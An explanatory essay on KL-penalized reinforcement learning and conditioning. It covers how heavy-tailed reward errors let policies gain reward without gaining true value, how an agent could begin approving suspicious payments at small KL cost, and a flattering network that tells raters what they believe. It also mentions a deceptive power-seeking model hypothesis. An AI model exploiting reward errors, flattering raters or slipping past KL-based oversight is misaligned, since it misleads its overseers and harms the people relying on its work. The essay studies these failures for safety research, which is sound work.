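Whether conditioning protects against a faulty reward depends on what we condition on. Suppose half of a reference model's replies are good, with a reward of 1, and nearly all the others are bad, with a reward of 0. One reply in a million is worthless text that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100.

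| Method | Good replies | Replies with the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Condition on r ≥ 1 | above 99.9% | 2 in a million |
| Tilted distribution, β = 10 | 51% | 2% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 5 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.1, rewards capped at 1 | above 99.9% | 2 in a million |

The threshold ignores the size of the mistaken score, while the tilted distribution weights the reply by the full score. No value of β fixes this, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the mistake leaves almost no preference for good replies over bad ones. Capping the rewards solves the problem, which supports the advice to use bounded rewards.

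A threshold gives less protection when errors in the reward can be of any size. Suppose the reward is a reply's true value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus an independent error. The next table shows the share of replies above a threshold whose true value is 1, for three error distributions. In the first column of results, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1; in the second, it exceeds x with probability exp(−x); in the third, it is normal with standard deviation 1.

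| Threshold | Error above x with probability 1/x² | Error above x with probability exp(−x) | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 73% | 87% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 55% | 73% | above 99.9% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 73% | above 99.9% |

With the 1/x² error, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for large errors. This error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential law. Formally, an error X is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t, and light-tailed if the average is finite for some positive t. A strict threshold therefore protects against a faulty reward only if large errors are rare enough.

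*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024) extends an earlier result about thresholds to KL-regularized training. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. Kwa shows that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true value is no higher than before training.

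The 1/x² error shows how this is possible. A policy can copy the reference model almost always and occasionally produce a reply whose error exceeds a huge cutoff t. The average error among replies above the cutoff is 2t.

| Cutoff | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL from π0 | Reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^8 | 1% | 0.13 | about 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | about 2,000 |
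| 100 million | 1 in 10^16 | 0.01% | 0.0027 | about 20,000 |

The reward rises and the KL divergence falls down the table, while half the replies in every row are truly valuable. The penalty therefore can't stop the policy from moving further down the table at any fixed β. Z is infinite at every β, so there is no posterior for training to approach.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. If true value and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1, tilting raises the average of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in reward is a gain in true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the conference paper on this work, proves that with light-tailed error, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true value. It also reports that the measured tails of existing reward models are consistent with light-tailed error. It warns that future sources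 of reward may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the world.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that someone who watched only the policy's outputs could hardly tell it from the reference model. A reader of the paper objected that the policy would have to encounter the extreme replies in training before it could learn to produce them, and that their rewards would stand out as outliers. This is a good reason to log rewards. A model that starts from the reference distribution would also need about 10^16 samples to find a reply of the last kind in the table. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training by sampling may never reach them. A more capable search for high rewards would weaken this protection.

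Length limits also give real language models a finite set of possible texts, so the reward has a maximum and Z is finite. The problem remains, though, because one large error can still give a text most of the probability, as the mistaken score of 100 did in the example.

Even a correctly enforced penalty measures changes in what the model writes, which may differ greatly from changes in outcomes. A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion, argues that developers want to limit the change in outcomes. Suppose an agent approves a suspicious payment in 1 of 1,000 cases before training and 1 of 10 afterwards. This adds about 0.37 to the KL divergence, less than many harmless wording changes in a long report.

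### Staying close to a prediction of a trusted person

Developers would ideally compare a model with a person they trust, but the reference model only predicts what people write. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* that the KL penalty could therefore be unreliable for an advanced agent, even if the reference model is an ideal Bayesian predictor.

Suppose such a predictor has observed a careful employee handling payments. It assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the employee will approve every request once the company moves to a new office. If this hypothesis otherwise predicts the same behaviour as its rivals, nothing the employee does before the move can count against it. After the move, an agent approves 1,000 requests in a row. The predictor assigned this sequence a probability of at least 1/1,000, so the 1,000 approvals together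 add at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the KL divergence.

After the first few approvals, the predictor assigns high probability to more of them, so the later ones add almost nothing to the divergence. If it had instead given each approval an independent probability of 1/1,000, the divergence would have been about 6,900. The divergence from the real employee would be infinite, because the employee would never behave this way. The predictor makes the mistake described in the earlier section on chance, because it treats the agent's own actions as evidence about someone else.

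The proof uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it. An ideal predictor based on this measure gives simpler hypotheses more weight. A behaviour that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of at least about one in a million, so an agent can adopt it in a new situation for a total KL penalty of about 13.9 nats, however long the behaviour continues. If the reward keeps accumulating, it will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

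Cohen and colleagues say the systems of the time were too weak to show this failure exactly, but they found evidence in a fine-tuned language model that it is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which would also rule out actions that the trusted person might never take. Hubinger's defence of staying close to the original model therefore works best where that model has enough data to be confident about what people would do.

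### Equal outputs from different processes

The equivalence concerns only output probabilities. Systems with the same output probabilities can still work differently inside, as the filtered model and the fine-tuned network compared earlier do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several hypotheses about what a pretrained language model might be, including a model of which token tends to follow which, a simulator that chooses from a repertoire of people, an agent that tries to predict accurately, and a deceptive agent that seeks power.

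For the three answers, one system might store the probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 and sample from them. Another might take answers from the reference model, look up each one's reward r, and keep it with probability exp(r − 2).

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a different learning rule that leads to the same result. The rule compares each reward with the predicted reward for that answer, instead of with the policy's average reward. Once the predicted reward for answer C is 2, receiving 2 has no further effect.

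In a simplified version, the system starts out expecting zero reward from each answer. After each try, it adds the same fraction of the surprise (the reward minus the expected reward) to that answer's expected reward and to its logit. The logits of A, B and C eventually rise by 0, 1 and 2, which multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r) and, after normalization, gives the posterior at β = 1, although the rule has no KL penalty or optimality variable. Doubling the fraction added to the logits alone would give the posterior at β = 0.5. Even with unlimited exploration, the system never converges to always answering C.

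If the designer changed C's reward from 2 to 0, the three systems would respond differently, in ways that could not be predicted from their earlier outputs. The system that looks up rewards would immediately output C only 7% of the time. The one that learns from surprises would reach the same probabilities after more training, and the one with stored probabilities would not change.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a related argument about trained networks. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. The resulting network need not represent reward, let alone try to obtain it. The learning rule above fits this description, since reward enters it only as a finite amount of reinforcement.

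Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically make a network pursue reward, but it doesn't rule this out. If predicting what a rater will approve helps a network score well, training will strengthen that computation too. Such a network might not react when the actual reward changes, because it relies on its learned prediction of approval. To detect this, researchers could tell the network in its prompt that the raters' preferences have changed, or look for the prediction inside the network.

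Networks can differ even more on unfamiliar prompts, because the reward and the KL penalty apply only to training prompts and don't directly constrain what a network does with others. Suppose one network has learned to answer like the expert in the earlier example and another like the flatterer, and the raters know the correct answer to every training question. Both networks give that answer in training, the expert because it is correct and the flatterer because the raters believe it. If they also word their answers alike, they have the same expected reward and the same KL penalty. Their answers differ only on questions the raters are wrong about.
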